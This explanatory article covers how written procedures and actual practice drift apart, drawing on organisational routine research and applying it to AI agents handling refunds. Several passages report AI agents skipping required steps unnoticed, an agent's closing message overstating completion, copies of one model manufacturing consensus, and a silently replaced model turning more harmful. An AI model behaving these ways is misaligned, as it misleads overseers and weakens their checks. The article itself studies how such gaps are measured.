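# How written procedures and actual agent practice diverge over time

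## What is the gap between a written procedure and actual practice?

A written procedure, such as a checklist or manual, gives directions for a piece of work. Practice is what workers actually do. The two rarely match completely. Workers skip steps, add others, change the order, or meet cases that the procedure's writers didn't anticipate, and the gap can grow for years without anyone deciding that it should. Organisational researchers have studied this in human workplaces for decades.

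The same question now arises for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, such as looking up a customer's record, editing a file or sending a payment. Companies direct these systems largely with written text, including policies and operating procedures. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, see a problem with this because the AI system receives only the procedure, while the organisation also relies on exceptions, its workers' judgment and what they have learnt from earlier failures.

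### A refund in five steps

Take an online shop that gives customers their money back when they return goods. Its written procedure has five steps:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Check the order.
3. Check the refund policy.
4. Pay the refund.
5. Notify the customer.

The shop can give these lines to a new employee or an AI agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an AI agent, because it involves exceptions and decisions that depend on context.

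### Text, understanding and action

Paying refunds is a routine, which the organisation researchers Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland defined in 2003 as "a repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions, involving multiple actors". The definition excludes one-off improvisations and one person's private habits. "Interdependent" means that one action relies on another: the shop cannot sensibly pay a refund before somebody has found the order. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) adds that a routine serves a particular task and that organisations usually try to regulate it, often by writing a procedure. If an AI agent takes over the refund desk, the routine still has several actors, because the customer, the warehouse and the accounts department still take part.

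Feldman and Pentland distinguished two aspects of any routine. The ostensive aspect is "the abstract, generalized idea of the routine, or the routine in principle". In the shop, this is what a worker means by "refunds" when saying "I'm on refunds this morning". The performative aspect consists of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". For example, on Tuesday at ten, one worker looks up an order, sees that the parcel came back damaged, asks the supervisor and pays half. People need the ostensive aspect to recognise Tuesday's actions as another refund or to repeat them, but no refund happens until someone carries it out. The word "ostensive" refers to pointing. People know a routine from the times they have seen it or taken part in it, just as they know the colour blue from the blue things others have pointed out to them.

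The written procedure is distinct from both the performance of a routine and the shared understanding of it. A routine exists only as long as people carry it out, but the text can remain even if nobody pays a refund for years. Feldman and Pentland warned against picturing the shared understanding, or ostensive aspect, as a single object like a standard operating procedure, since each participant's understanding depends on role and point of view. The shop has one text, but its customer-service worker may think of a refund as the end of a complaint, its accountant as an entry that has to balance, and its fraud specialist as a risk. Some of them may never have read the text. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) argue that routines connect the people who perform them, and that through these connections people come to agree on what to do and how it fits into the organisation's larger work.

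Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of office filing shows how practice can differ from a written procedure. The procedure, filing in triplicate, had seven clear steps. As Feldman and colleagues retell the study, real cases soon became complicated, and the workers used their practical sense to make it look in the end as if they had followed the steps, so anyone who later compared the finished file with the procedure would probably have found a match.

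Managers who overlook the difference between a written procedure and actual practice expect too much of the text. In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) used a failed software implementation to argue that designing an artifact, such as a form, a program or a rulebook, is not the same as designing the pattern of action people will produce with it. Written procedures do affect practice, though. Pentland and Feldman's early work placed them outside the routine itself, and in 2011 Luciana D'Adderio argued for moving them back to its centre. On D'Adderio's account, a rule takes effect only in combination with people's intentions, their software and their other equipment, so its influence can be weak in one workplace and strong in another.

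Matsubayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*, reviewed Feldman's and Pentland's writings and found that the interpretation of "ostensive" has shifted in stages since 2003 and remains ambiguous. In 2016 Feldman proposed speaking of "patterning", the activity of creating patterns, and much later research has done the same. The 2003 meaning is still more useful for comparing a routine with a text, because it separates what people think they are doing from what they do.

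### What plays each part when an AI agent does the work

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, the web edition of the same guide, divides an AI agent into a language model, tools and instructions. The instructions are text and come in several forms. One is the system prompt, which the developer places before the conversation. Another is an operating procedure, which can consist of steps in ordinary language. Google Cloud's *Playbook instructions* documents one such format, in which a step may also name a tool or route the customer to another procedure. The five refund steps would fit this format almost unchanged.

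Coding agents, which write and change software, also read an instruction file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, when they start work on a project. The AGENTS.md website calls its format a "README for agents", after the introductory file that programmers write for one another. The sample files on the site contain commands for installing and testing the software and style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) adds to these the location of relevant code, files that need special handling, and the conditions a change must meet before it is complete. The AGENTS.md format has no mandatory sections.

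Written instructions influence an AI agent without determining what it does. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, the content of CLAUDE.md is "context, not enforced configuration", and strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. If two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. A company that wants more certainty has to add code that automatically tests or blocks actions, regardless of what the agent has read or decided.

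A session is one continuous run of an AI agent, from its first input to its end. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can consider at one time. Unlike a human worker, who would remember Monday's refunds on Tuesday, an AI agent of this kind starts Tuesday's session with only what its files contain.

The performative aspect corresponds to the AI agent's actions, which software can record. A trace is the time-ordered record of the actions in one case. For a refund, it might have four entries: a customer look-up, an order look-up, a payment and a message. None of these entries is the policy check. Perhaps the agent skipped it, or perhaps the policy was already in the system prompt and the agent didn't need a tool to consult it. The trace is better evidence than the agent's closing message that everything is in order, but it can be incomplete.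 Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points out that traces can repeatedly show the same sequence of planning, retrieval, solving, verification and synthesis. Liu compares these patterns to routines because they recur and coordinate actions that depend on one another.

It is unclear what could count as the AI agent's understanding of a routine. One candidate is the model's general knowledge. Its training text will have included many descriptions of refunds, which it can use to fill in missing steps, but that knowledge is about refunds in general and doesn't come from this particular shop. Memory notes are closer to a worker's understanding because they develop from earlier performances of the routine. Claude Code, for example, writes notes for itself from users' corrections and preferences, including workflow habits, and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its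 main notes file into every session. But these notes are also plain text that a user can open, edit or delete, so they could equally count as another written procedure, with the AI agent as its author.

Liu is sceptical of the human analogy because, in Liu's view, AI agents' recurring patterns rest on prompts, memory, tools and permissions, while human routines rest on socialisation, identity and trust. An AI reviewer reviews because of its role description and permissions, not because it belongs to a profession. This claim is theoretical, since Liu's simulations and test runs measure how efficiently different arrangements of AI agents work, not whether any of them understands a routine. If the claim is right, the shared understanding of refunds stays with the shop's human staff, and the written procedure has to spell out more for an AI agent than for a new employee, who learns the rest from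 colleagues.

OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents*, a tutorial for programmers, defines a "routine" as a list of written instructions together with the tools for carrying them out. An organisation researcher would call that the written procedure, and would use "routine" for what the agent then does.

### Starting gap, drift and stale instructions

People often call any mismatch between a written procedure and actual practice "drift". At a refund desk, for example, the mismatch can arise in quite different ways.

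A starting gap exists from the first day. The shop's text requires workers to match the customer's name with the account that placed the order, but some requests come from people who received the item as a gift and have no account. Experienced workers have always asked these customers for a gift receipt and given them store credit, but nobody wrote that down. An AI agent that has only the text will turn such customers away or improvise. Li and Zhao give a similar invented example, in which the policy is to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. The policy doesn't cover a customer who wanted a concrete refund amount and became angrier with repeated empathy. When the AI system gets this wrong, people may blame a lack of common sense, although the exception was never in the text. A starting gap can also come from the performer, when the text is complete but the AI agent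 skips the order check in some cases from its first session on.

Drift is a gradual change in practice that nobody decided on. In January the shop's workers verify every customer's identity. In spring one of them recognises a regular caller's voice and skips the questions, and nothing bad happens. Colleagues start skipping them for their own regulars, then for small refunds. By the following winter, workers check identity only for large refunds, although the written procedure has not changed and the reason for the check still applies.

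A stale instruction was once right but no longer fits the work. For example, the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the AI agent's instructions still list 30, so it keeps paying refunds that the shop no longer owes. Its conformance, the degree to which its traces match the written procedure, is perfect. The human workers heard about the new period at a meeting and correctly apply it, so they depart from the written procedure. Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting rules.

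The right remedy depends on why practice differs from the text. Suppose a trace shows a payment without an identity check. The customer may have been a gift recipient, in which case the shop should add the exception to the text. The check may have lapsed through habit, in which case the shop needs to restore it, for instance with software that blocks payment until someone has verified the customer. Or the shop may have moved identity verification to the website's login page last year, in which case somebody should delete the step from the text. A manager who picks the wrong explanation can do damage. Deleting the step after drift makes fraud easier, enforcing a stale step makes honest customers prove their identity twice, and training on the existing text doesn't help gift recipients. To tell which explanation is right, the manager also needs earlier traces and the history of the text and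 the shop's systems. More than one explanation may apply, since a text with a starting gap can go stale while practice drifts.

### Where the study of routines came from

Early writers hardly distinguished routines from written procedures. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Frederick Taylor argued that managers should find the best way to do a task and instruct workers to follow it. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert, whose approach became known as the Carnegie School, studied how firms make decisions when people have limited time and attention, and gave routines a large role in their explanation. In 1958, March and Simon described routines as "performance programs", fixed responses to a defined stimulus that an organisation has learnt over time. Cyert and March argued in 1963 that stable standard operating procedures allowed firms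 to cope with uncertainty.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter brought the idea into evolutionary economics in 1982. They used "routine" for all regular and predictable behaviour of firms. They compared routines to genes, because the environment selects them, and to memory, because organisations "remember by doing". Like Cyert and March, they allowed for some change but treated stability as the defining feature. Much of the later economic work on firms' capabilities went further and assumed that individuals execute routines as designed, which rules out a gap between procedure and practice.

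The practice-based view took shape around 2000 and began from observation of people at work. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, set out to learn what keeps routines stable. The study followed five routines in the student housing department of a large American state university, including hiring, budgeting and closing the residence halls for the summer. Feldman chose annual routines because they seemed the least likely to change. Over four years and about 1,750 hours of observation, participation and conversation, Feldman found that most of them were changing substantially. At first, job applicants applied to each residence hall separately and could receive several offers or rejections. Later they sent in one application, went through central screening and received a single offer. The hiring routine was still recognisably the same, because people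 still applied, sat interviews and received answers.

One department cannot show how common such change is, and a reorganisation like the one in hiring is not drift, because it requires deliberate decisions. But Feldman traced the changes to participants' reactions to earlier rounds of the routine, whereas previous accounts had mostly attributed change to crises, new technology or other outside shocks. Three years later, Feldman and Pentland used the ostensive and performative aspects in a theory of how people change a routine by carrying it out.

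## Why does carrying out a routine change it?

In the university housing department, people judged the results of each round of a routine, and their judgments shaped the next round. Feldman saw this even in something as mundane as charging students for broken furniture.

### How results feed back into a routine

At the end of each school year, staff inspected the students' rooms for damage, often after the students had left. The building directors, who usually ran one residence hall each, therefore ended up dealing with the parents, who paid without fuss, often through the father's secretary. The directors disliked how easy this was, because they thought of themselves as educators and the students never had to face what they had broken. One director drew up an inventory of each room's condition, which students and staff filled in at the start of the year and went over together before the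 students moved out. Other directors took up the idea in the second year of the study, and by the end of the fourth all of them used it. They changed the routine to suit their idea of their job, even though, as Feldman points out, the old version recovered costs more efficiently, since it needed fewer people and no appointments at the busiest time of the year.

Moving 10,000 students into a dozen residence halls over a three-day weekend used to cause traffic jams and anger parents. A central administrator arranged with the police to make the streets outside the halls one-way, and families got thirty minutes to unload. Once the cars moved freely, the carpet sellers who had set up in the lobbies became the next obstacle, so staff negotiated a separate place for them. Then, without the housing staff knowing, the athletic department scheduled a home football game for the Saturday when move-in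 normally began. Although this was an outside shock, the staff's reaction still depended on previous rounds. They had come to expect a smooth weekend and moved the dates to protect it.

In the hiring routine, a successful change opened a gap between the official procedure and practice. The building directors had supported central screening almost unanimously because it promised to save time. The screening also made the roughly 350 student staff more alike in ability, and central administrators took the opportunity to train staff from each hall as specialists in problems such as eating disorders. But the building directors wanted varied teams whose members could connect with different residents. Before the change, one hall had hired a student with a reputation for partying, partly because he would relate better to residents who had little in common with other staff. Although the directors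 knew the new rules and had helped introduce them, they began to bypass the official hiring process to get more varied teams.

Feldman sorts such reactions into three kinds. Participants repair a routine when it fails to produce what they intended or produces something they don't want. They expand it when a result opens up a new possibility, as the uniform staff did for the administrators. They strive when a result is acceptable but falls short of an ideal. Repair can end change, because people may leave a routine alone once it works. Expanding and striving can go on indefinitely, because each improvement raises the standard for the next round. In Feldman's model, plans lead to actions and actions to outcomes, and people compare the outcomes with their ideals before they plan again.

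The annual cycle gave people months to think about what had gone wrong. Most participants were professionals with discretion over their work, and their superiors encouraged change. Feldman claims only that routines have the potential to change continuously, which other conditions may suppress. A routine that runs more often, such as handling refunds at a desk where customers are always waiting, might change faster, or it might be harder to change because the next round begins before anyone has thought about the last one.

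### Variation, selection and retention

In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Feldman and Pentland turned these observations into a general theory. The shared understanding of a routine lets people guide, account for and refer to particular performances. A refund worker uses it to decide what to do next, to explain to a supervisor what took so long, and to tell a colleague that refunds are slow today. Performances in turn create, maintain and modify the shared understanding. The first refunds in a new shop give its workers an idea of what a refund involves, each ordinary refund confirms that idea, and enough unusual ones change it.

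Suppose a shop's procedure requires customers to return goods before getting a refund. A customer reports a broken lamp with a clear photograph, and a worker refunds the money at once. This is a variation, one of many small differences in how workers handle refunds. The customer writes back with thanks and the shop saves the postage, so the worker does the same next time and two colleagues copy it. They have now selected this variation over others. A new employee later learns the job by watching them and assumes that accepting a photograph is the shop's normal way of handling breakages. The group has now retained the variation, and it will survive even if the worker who started it leaves. The routine changed without an order, a crisis or new technology.

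The people doing the work keep or drop variations based on the outcomes they see. A grateful customer writes to the refund desk, but losses from faked photographs may appear months later in the accounts department. Practice can therefore drift in a harmful direction even if everyone reacts sensibly to what they see. Accident researchers have studied this possibility under the names "practical drift" and "normalization of deviance".

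A routine can vary from one occasion to the next without changing. In 1994, Brian Pentland and Henry Rueter compared a routine to a grammar, which allows speakers to form many different sentences. Likewise, two refunds can follow different steps and both be normal for the shop. In Feldman's account, the grammar itself can change when participants add new kinds of action or new rules for combining them. The housing department's hiring routine, for instance, came to include classes for applicants and a meeting where directors decided who would hire whom. Before calling an odd refund drift, a manager would need to know whether workers have always handled such cases that way.

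### Why many routines stay much the same

Earlier researchers had good reasons to see routines as sources of stability. Cyert and March thought that many rules change slowly enough for a model of the firm to assume only modest changes. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan suggested in 1994, based on a laboratory study, that people store routines partly as procedural memory, the kind of memory that holds skills. People cannot easily put such knowledge into words, so it is hard to discuss and revise. Connie Gersick and Richard Hackman listed five occasions on which groups change their habits, including a failure, a milestone and a new situation. On this view, a group carries on as before between these occasions.

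Flexible performance doesn't guarantee lasting change either. *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* draws on participant observation at a high-tech manufacturer, where a routine persisted even though people adapted it to each situation. The paper attributes this to both the different intentions that individuals and groups bring to a routine and the organisation around them. At the refund desk, a worker may pay on a photograph once, for a customer in a hurry, without anyone treating it as a precedent. Warehouse staff may also still expect a parcel for every refund, and their queries would push workers back towards the old way.

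Nelson and Winter, who had compared routines to genes, later accepted that routines can change from within. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), which they wrote with Markus Becker and Nathalie Lazaric, they agree that routines are often "effortful accomplishments" and that some important sources of change are closely tied to them. The two traditions now differ mainly in emphasis. Both accept that a routine can persist for years or change from within, but it is still unclear which conditions lead to each outcome.

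### How far a written procedure holds practice in place

Pentland and Feldman see a routine as a generative system, meaning that it produces patterns of action anew each time people carry it out. For that reason, they warn against relying on documents, as a manager might do by writing a procedure down more carefully to stop unwanted change.

D'Adderio (2011), in *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, rejects both the view that written procedures determine what people do and the view that they are so open to interpretation that they hardly matter. D'Adderio also points out that the procedure itself changes as people use it. In a particular workplace, comparing the text with the participants' shared understanding shows how far their ideas have diverged from it, and comparing it with their performances shows how much control it has. At the refund desk, workers might believe in the identity check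 but skip it under pressure, or perform it every day while thinking it pointless. The traces alone would not reveal the second group's doubts, and those workers may drop the check as soon as nobody is watching.

According to D'Adderio, building a rule into software makes it more persistent. For example, a payment form can require an order number, and it will still require one when the staff changes or everyone is busy. But the form can't ensure that workers actually check the order. A worker who can't find the right number may enter one from another order, and the records will then wrongly show that the check was made.

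To copy a routine to a new site, somebody has to put it into words or charts, and people at the new site have to turn these back into action. D'Adderio cites earlier researchers who found that this last step produces a new routine, adapted to the new place. Handing a shop's refund procedure to an AI agent is a similar transfer. The agent gets the five steps, but not the colleagues, the warehouse's queries or the memory of last year's frauds.

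An organisation may also write or change a rule to match what its members already do. Feldman compares rule changes to dictionary entries, which editors add after people have used a word for some time. If the shop rewrites its procedure to accept photographs, the text and the practice match again, but only because the text changed. Someone who has only the latest version of the text could not tell that practice had changed.

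### A simulation of many small changes

The theory explains how single variations survive, but not what happens when hundreds of them accumulate. Brian Pentland, Peng Liu, Waldemar Kremser and Thorvald Hærem address this in *Can Small Variations Accumulate into Big Changes?* (2021), using a simulation they had published a year earlier.

They represent a process as a network. Michigan State University's *Networks of Action*, a page from Pentland's research project, explains that the nodes are the steps of the routine and that a link from one step to another means the second can follow the first. The five refund steps in their fixed order make a chain with four links and a single path from the identity check to the customer's notification. If some workers go straight from the order check to payment, the network gains a link and has two paths. If others go straight from the identity check to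 the policy check, it has three. Adding a link from the policy check to the notification, for refunds that the shop refuses, brings the total to five, because this link can be combined with an earlier shortcut. If every step could lead to any later step, there would be eight paths, and a process of ten steps would have 256.

In the simulation, the researchers added and removed links in small steps and found that this can bring the network to self-organised criticality. In physics, this term describes a system that moves by itself towards a point where a small disturbance can have very large effects. For example, adding one more grain to a growing sandpile may move nothing or may start an avalanche. As the simulated process approached such a state, another small change could set off a burst of complexity and rearrange much of the network. Processes with adaptive programming were prone to these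 bursts, unlike those with deterministic programming, in which the software follows fixed rules.

In their later interpretation, Pentland and colleagues explain that large changes of this kind require forgetting as well as accumulation. If workers add shortcuts but never forget the original path, the variations pile up, and the shop can still return to the full refund procedure. Once workers have stopped using the old path and forgotten it, returning to it may become impossible. A manager who then orders everyone back to the written steps may find that nobody knows how to carry them out.

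The bursts come from a simulation, not from observing a workplace, and they follow from the researchers' rules for how links appear and disappear. Field data for comparison were scarce when the model was published. *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs* (Pentland, Vaast and Wolf, 2020) notes that little research had so far both measured process change and built theory about it. The simulation still gives a reason to distrust a calm record, because if small departures can interact, several years of gradual drift don't guarantee that the next year will be similar.

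### What the theory requires of an AI agent

Feldman linked a routine's potential for change to its human participants, who think about what they do and care how it turns out. According to Liu, the recurring patterns in AI agents' traces lack the human agency, memory and on-the-spot repair that people bring to routines. An AI agent may meet some of the theory's requirements and not others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

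A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can handle the same refund request differently on two occasions. Unless one case can influence the next, this randomness only makes its actions vary around a fixed average.

Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012), in *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, simulated groups of individuals with three kinds of memory: procedural memory for skills, declarative memory for facts, and transactive memory for who knows what. In their simulation, all three matter to how routines form and adapt. Hauke, Achter and Meyer (2020), in *Theory Development Via Replicated Simulations and the Added Value of Standards*, rebuilt it to develop the theory further. An AI agent's nearest equivalent to procedural memory is its language model's weights, the numerical values that training sets. These ordinarily stay the same from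 one refund to the next, so the agent's skill doesn't change with each case, whereas a human worker gets quicker and perhaps more careless. The agent gets facts and knowledge of who does what mostly as text, in the context window or in files, so anything it keeps from its own cases between rounds of training has to be in that text.

Reflection requires information about outcomes and a standard to compare them with. An AI agent that pays a refund and closes the case will not normally learn that the customer's bank reversed the original payment three weeks later, but developers can build in such feedback. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a year in a software company with fifteen AI agents as boss, managers and staff. Their system turns yearly goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, carries out the tasks, summarises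 results and obstacles, and revises the plans. This is close to the cycle observed in the housing department, except that the researchers set the company's top-level objective, while the housing staff's ideals changed as they saw what was possible.

How reliably the system carried out its plans depended heavily on the language model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the six models Zhu and colleagues tested, the simulated company met about 82% of its monthly checkpoints on time and 93% eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, it met 58% of its weekly checkpoints on time and 68% eventually. All six models are well behind those now in use. The figures also measure whether plans get carried out, not whether practice stays close to a written procedure. They therefore support the claim that an AI system can contain a feedback loop, but not the claim that the loop causes drift.

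The theory also relies on several participants who see things differently. The hiring routine kept changing because building directors and administrators disagreed about what counted as a good result. AI agents can have different roles, but if they run on the same language model they may make the same mistakes, and Liu warns that they can manufacture consensus. Approval of a shortcut by three copies of one model is therefore weaker evidence that it is sound than its adoption by three workers, who each had a chance to object.

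In many organisations, people will do the reflecting that the software can't. Ruissalo, in *Transition to Human-AI Work* (2024), followed a Finnish accounting company for two years as it introduced an AI system that predicts how to enter invoices in the accounts, and carried out 66 interviews. When the system's confidence in an entry fell below a threshold, the software listed it for an accountant to correct or confirm. Accountants could also switch the system on or off for individual clients and suppliers. Ruissalo distinguishes adaptive change, which comes from outside a routine, from generative change, which participants create as they perform it. The new system came from outside, since a development unit chose the tasks without the accountants, but the accountants could still adapt and expand their own routines around it. The system only made predictions and was not an AI agent in the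 sense used here, but the case suggests that a routine can keep changing after software takes over some of its steps, as long as people decide when to rely on the software.

### Three carriers of change

For practice to drift, the effects of one case must carry over to later ones. With human workers, this happens because they remember past cases and watch one another. With an AI agent, it can happen in three ways: through the context of a single session, through stored memory and edited files, or through retraining or replacement of the model.

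Within one session, earlier cases remain in the context window while the AI agent handles new ones. If it skips the policy check on the twelfth customer's refund, the record of that refund is part of the text it uses to decide what to do for the thirteenth. The agent can also forget rules in a long session, because the software may replace older text with a summary when the context window fills up. A rule that the summary omits no longer affects the session unless the software loads it again. Liu describes a related weakness in groups of AI agents, which lose context when they hand work to one another and treat compressed summaries as authoritative.

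Stored memory lasts longer. In their simulated company, Zhu and colleagues had every result saved to a shared pool that later tasks drew on, with a record of who produced it and what it relied on. Such a record makes mistakes traceable to their origin. Without one, an entry can become what Liu calls "the durable version of what the system takes to be true". An AI agent can write a rule after a single case, whereas the dictionary editor in Feldman's comparison waits until a word is in common use. If a supervisor tells the agent to skip the identity check for one well-known customer, it might note that regular customers don't need the check. Stored entries can also be forgotten, because those beyond Claude Code's loading limit may drop out of use.

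Retraining changes the model itself. The Finnish accounting company trained its system on its accumulated data, so the accountants' past habits, including any departures from the official rules, could become the system's normal behaviour. A shop that trained a model on old refund records could pass on its workers' shortcuts in the same way. More often, a provider replaces the model for reasons unrelated to the shop. Replacement only partly fits the definition of drift. Somebody decides to install the new model, and the change is sudden, but perhaps nobody decided that the AI agent should treat the policy check differently.

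Each carrier leads one to expect a different pattern in the traces:

| Carrier | When practice would change | Where the change would appear | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | Gradually, as cases accumulate in the session | In that session only | Starting a new session |
| Stored memory and edited files | In steps that match the dates of entries or edits | In every later session that reads the same files | Restoring the earlier files |
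| Retraining or model replacement | Abruptly, when the new model comes into use | In every session that uses the new model | Returning to the old model |

The likely direction of change also differs. Within a session, an AI agent is likely to repeat what it has already done, right or wrong. Stored memory is likely to move practice towards users' corrections and the actions they approved, which may be closer to the written procedure or further from it. A new model could move practice in either direction, and a more capable one might follow the written procedure better than its predecessor.

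These predictions can fail. If skipped checks become more common late in a session, the cause may be the length of the text, which could weaken the effect of the instructions, rather than the earlier refunds. An experimenter could separate the two causes by filling the context window with the same amount of unrelated material. A later section covers experiments on AI agents that bear on this question. If sessions are always short and fresh, the AI agent stores nothing, and the model stays the same, the share of refunds without a policy check should be as high in January as in December. A share that was high but steady would be a starting gap. If the share rose during the year anyway, the shop should look for a change in its customers, its tools or the other text that the AI agent receives.

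## How can the gap be measured?

When software records every refund, a shop can compare the records with the written procedure to measure conformance, or with earlier records to measure change in practice, which may or may not be drift. Either result can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose workers skip the policy check in 10 of 100 refunds in January. In June they check the policy every time but skip the identity check in 10 of 100. Conformance is 90% in both months, although practice has changed in a way that makes fraud easier. Now suppose practice stays as it was in January and the shop deletes the policy check from its procedure. Conformance drops from 90% to 10%, because the 90 refunds that include the check now contain an extra step.

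### Comparing traces with the procedure

Conformance checking is a branch of process mining, the analysis of business processes from the event logs that software keeps. As Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, it needs a set of traces and a process model, a formal description of the sequences the organisation allows. Somebody therefore has to translate the written procedure into a model, and the text may not settle every question. If the refund procedure doesn't specify whether workers may check the policy before the order, but the model forbids it, the software will report violations of a rule that isn't in the procedure.

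One method breaks the model into separate rules and tests each trace against them. For the refund desk, the rules might allow at most one payment per case, require a notification after every payment, and forbid payment before the identity check. The result shows which rule was broken, and the shop can limit the rules to the ones it cares about. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts this kind of check to AI agents that use tools. Another method replays the trace on the model, passing a token from step to step, and counts the places where a token is missing or left over.

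Rehse and colleagues describe a third method, alignment, as the state of the art. The software looks for the allowed sequence closest to the trace. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes this as inserting and deleting steps until the trace fits the model. If a trace contains an identity check, an order check, a payment and a notification, all four steps match the refund procedure, but the policy check is missing. If the worker had also phoned the warehouse, the call would count as an extra step.

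A step done out of order counts as two deviations. If a worker verifies the customer only after paying, the identity check counts as missing before the payment and as an extra step after it. Sometimes several alignments are equally good. For example, if a worker swaps the first two steps, the software may report either that the order check came too early or that the identity check came too late.

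The software calculates a fitness score by dividing the penalty for the best alignment by the penalty for the worst case and subtracting the result from 1. If each missing or inserted step adds one penalty point, the best alignment for the refund without a policy check has a penalty of 1. In the worst case nothing matches, so the software deletes all four recorded steps and inserts all five prescribed ones, for a penalty of 9. The fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. A refund without the identity check would get the same score as one without the notification, unless the analyst assigns a higher penalty to the identity check.

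A low score doesn't prove that the worker did something wrong. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* points out that deviations can also reveal good practices that the designers of a process hadn't thought of.

### Skipped steps in a simulated coffee shop

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) applied conformance checking to a simulated coffee shop in which four AI agents take orders, manage stock, prepare drinks and decide on refunds. All four used GPT-4.1. Eighteen industry practitioners generated 371 cases in an hour of using the system.

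Logs from such systems mainly help programmers find errors, so the researchers first converted the logs into a format that ordinary process-mining software can read. Each conversation became one case. Its events included the customer's messages and each language model call, tool use and handover between AI agents.

The comparison with the specification showed that two of the AI agents skipped steps. The order-taking agent did not calculate the total. The drink-making agent did not estimate the preparation time and then remade an item, which counted as an inserted step. In one group of 17 similar orders, 13 included the time estimate before preparation and 4 did not. All 17 were completed, so a manager who checked only whether customers got their drinks would not have noticed the difference.

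These figures don't measure how often AI agents skip steps in real work, because the researchers deliberately induced some of the failures, including hallucinations and endless loops, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. Standard software still found the omissions once the traces were in the right format. When the practitioners chose the most valuable kinds of insight, 78% picked the comparison of process variants, which shows whether the AI agents handled similar orders alike, and 44% picked compliance, which shows whether they followed the specification.

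### Comparing practice with its own past

Comparing variants or time periods doesn't require a written procedure. Process-mining researchers call changes between periods "concept drift", even if a manager ordered them. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) distinguishes sudden changes, in which a new way of working takes over all cases at once, from gradual ones, in which the old and new ways coexist for a while. Changes can also recur, for example with the seasons, or come in a series of smaller steps. Only changes that happen gradually and without a decision are drift in the narrower sense.

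Conformance checking can detect change if the model is built from the traces instead of the written procedure. *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes* (2019) uses it this way to find sudden changes, and its method was more accurate than earlier ones on 68 artificial event logs.

In *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, Pentland and colleagues use a simpler method. They build a network like the one in Pentland's simulation, but from recorded events, and weight each link by the number of times the second event directly followed the first. To compare two periods, they calculate the cosine similarity of their lists of link weights. This is 1 if the links occur in the same proportions and 0 if the periods have no links in common. Total volume doesn't affect the result, so a week with 200 refunds and a week with 100 can have a similarity of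 1.

The periods must be long enough to include the usual variety of cases and short enough to reveal a change. Pentland and other colleagues had earlier found more than 1,000 different paths through a single invoice-approval process. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds the same kind of network from AI agents' traces and uses it to predict the next step or a failure.

### Unexplained changes at four dermatology clinics

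Pentland and colleagues tried their method on the electronic medical records of four dermatology clinics at the University of Rochester Medical Center. The data covered over 57,000 patient visits in 2016 and 2017 and contained about 7.5 million time-stamped records, an average of 133 per visit. They distinguished 300 kinds of event and built one network per clinic per day. They compared each network with the network from a fixed reference day, and each five-day period with the five days before it.

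The networks of all four clinics barely changed for months at a time, then changed abruptly on the same four dates: 7 June 2016, 1 September 2016, 15 April 2017 and 1 September 2017. The clinical staff hadn't noticed any change and couldn't explain the findings. The IT staff ruled out system upgrades and errors in retrieving the data.

The June change came from a privacy control the hospital had added to psychiatric data, which dermatologists don't normally need. The dermatologists never saw the control, but it left entries in the records of their patients' visits. The other dates marked the beginning and end of flu season, when staff asked every patient about vaccination and recorded the answer. Staff didn't think of this as a change because it happened every year. The networks returned to their earlier form in April, but the June change was permanent.

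None of these changes was drift, since the hospital deliberately changed its software in June and the dermatologists carried on as before. Flu season did change what the staff did, but on fixed dates and only for part of the year. The traces showed when the changes happened and how large they were, but the researchers had to talk to the staff to find out why. A shop that finds a change in its refund traces should check for software updates, seasonal sales and edits to the procedure before blaming the workers. *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces* (2020) adds workload as another possible cause.

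With an AI agent, the provider may also have replaced the model, possibly without changing the name customers use for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

### A worked example from the refund desk

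Suppose the refund desk handles 100 refunds in week 1. Ninety traces contain all five steps in the right order, and ten skip the policy check. By week 6, the split is 60 and 40. The weights of the links are as follows:

| Link | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 1 × week 6 | Week 1 squared | Week 6 squared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity check → order check | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
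| Order check → policy check | 90 | 60 | 5,400 | 8,100 | 3,600 |
| Policy check → payment | 90 | 60 | 5,400 | 8,100 | 3,600 |
| Order check → payment | 10 | 40 | 400 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Payment → notification | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Sum** | | | **31,200** | **36,300** | **28,800** |

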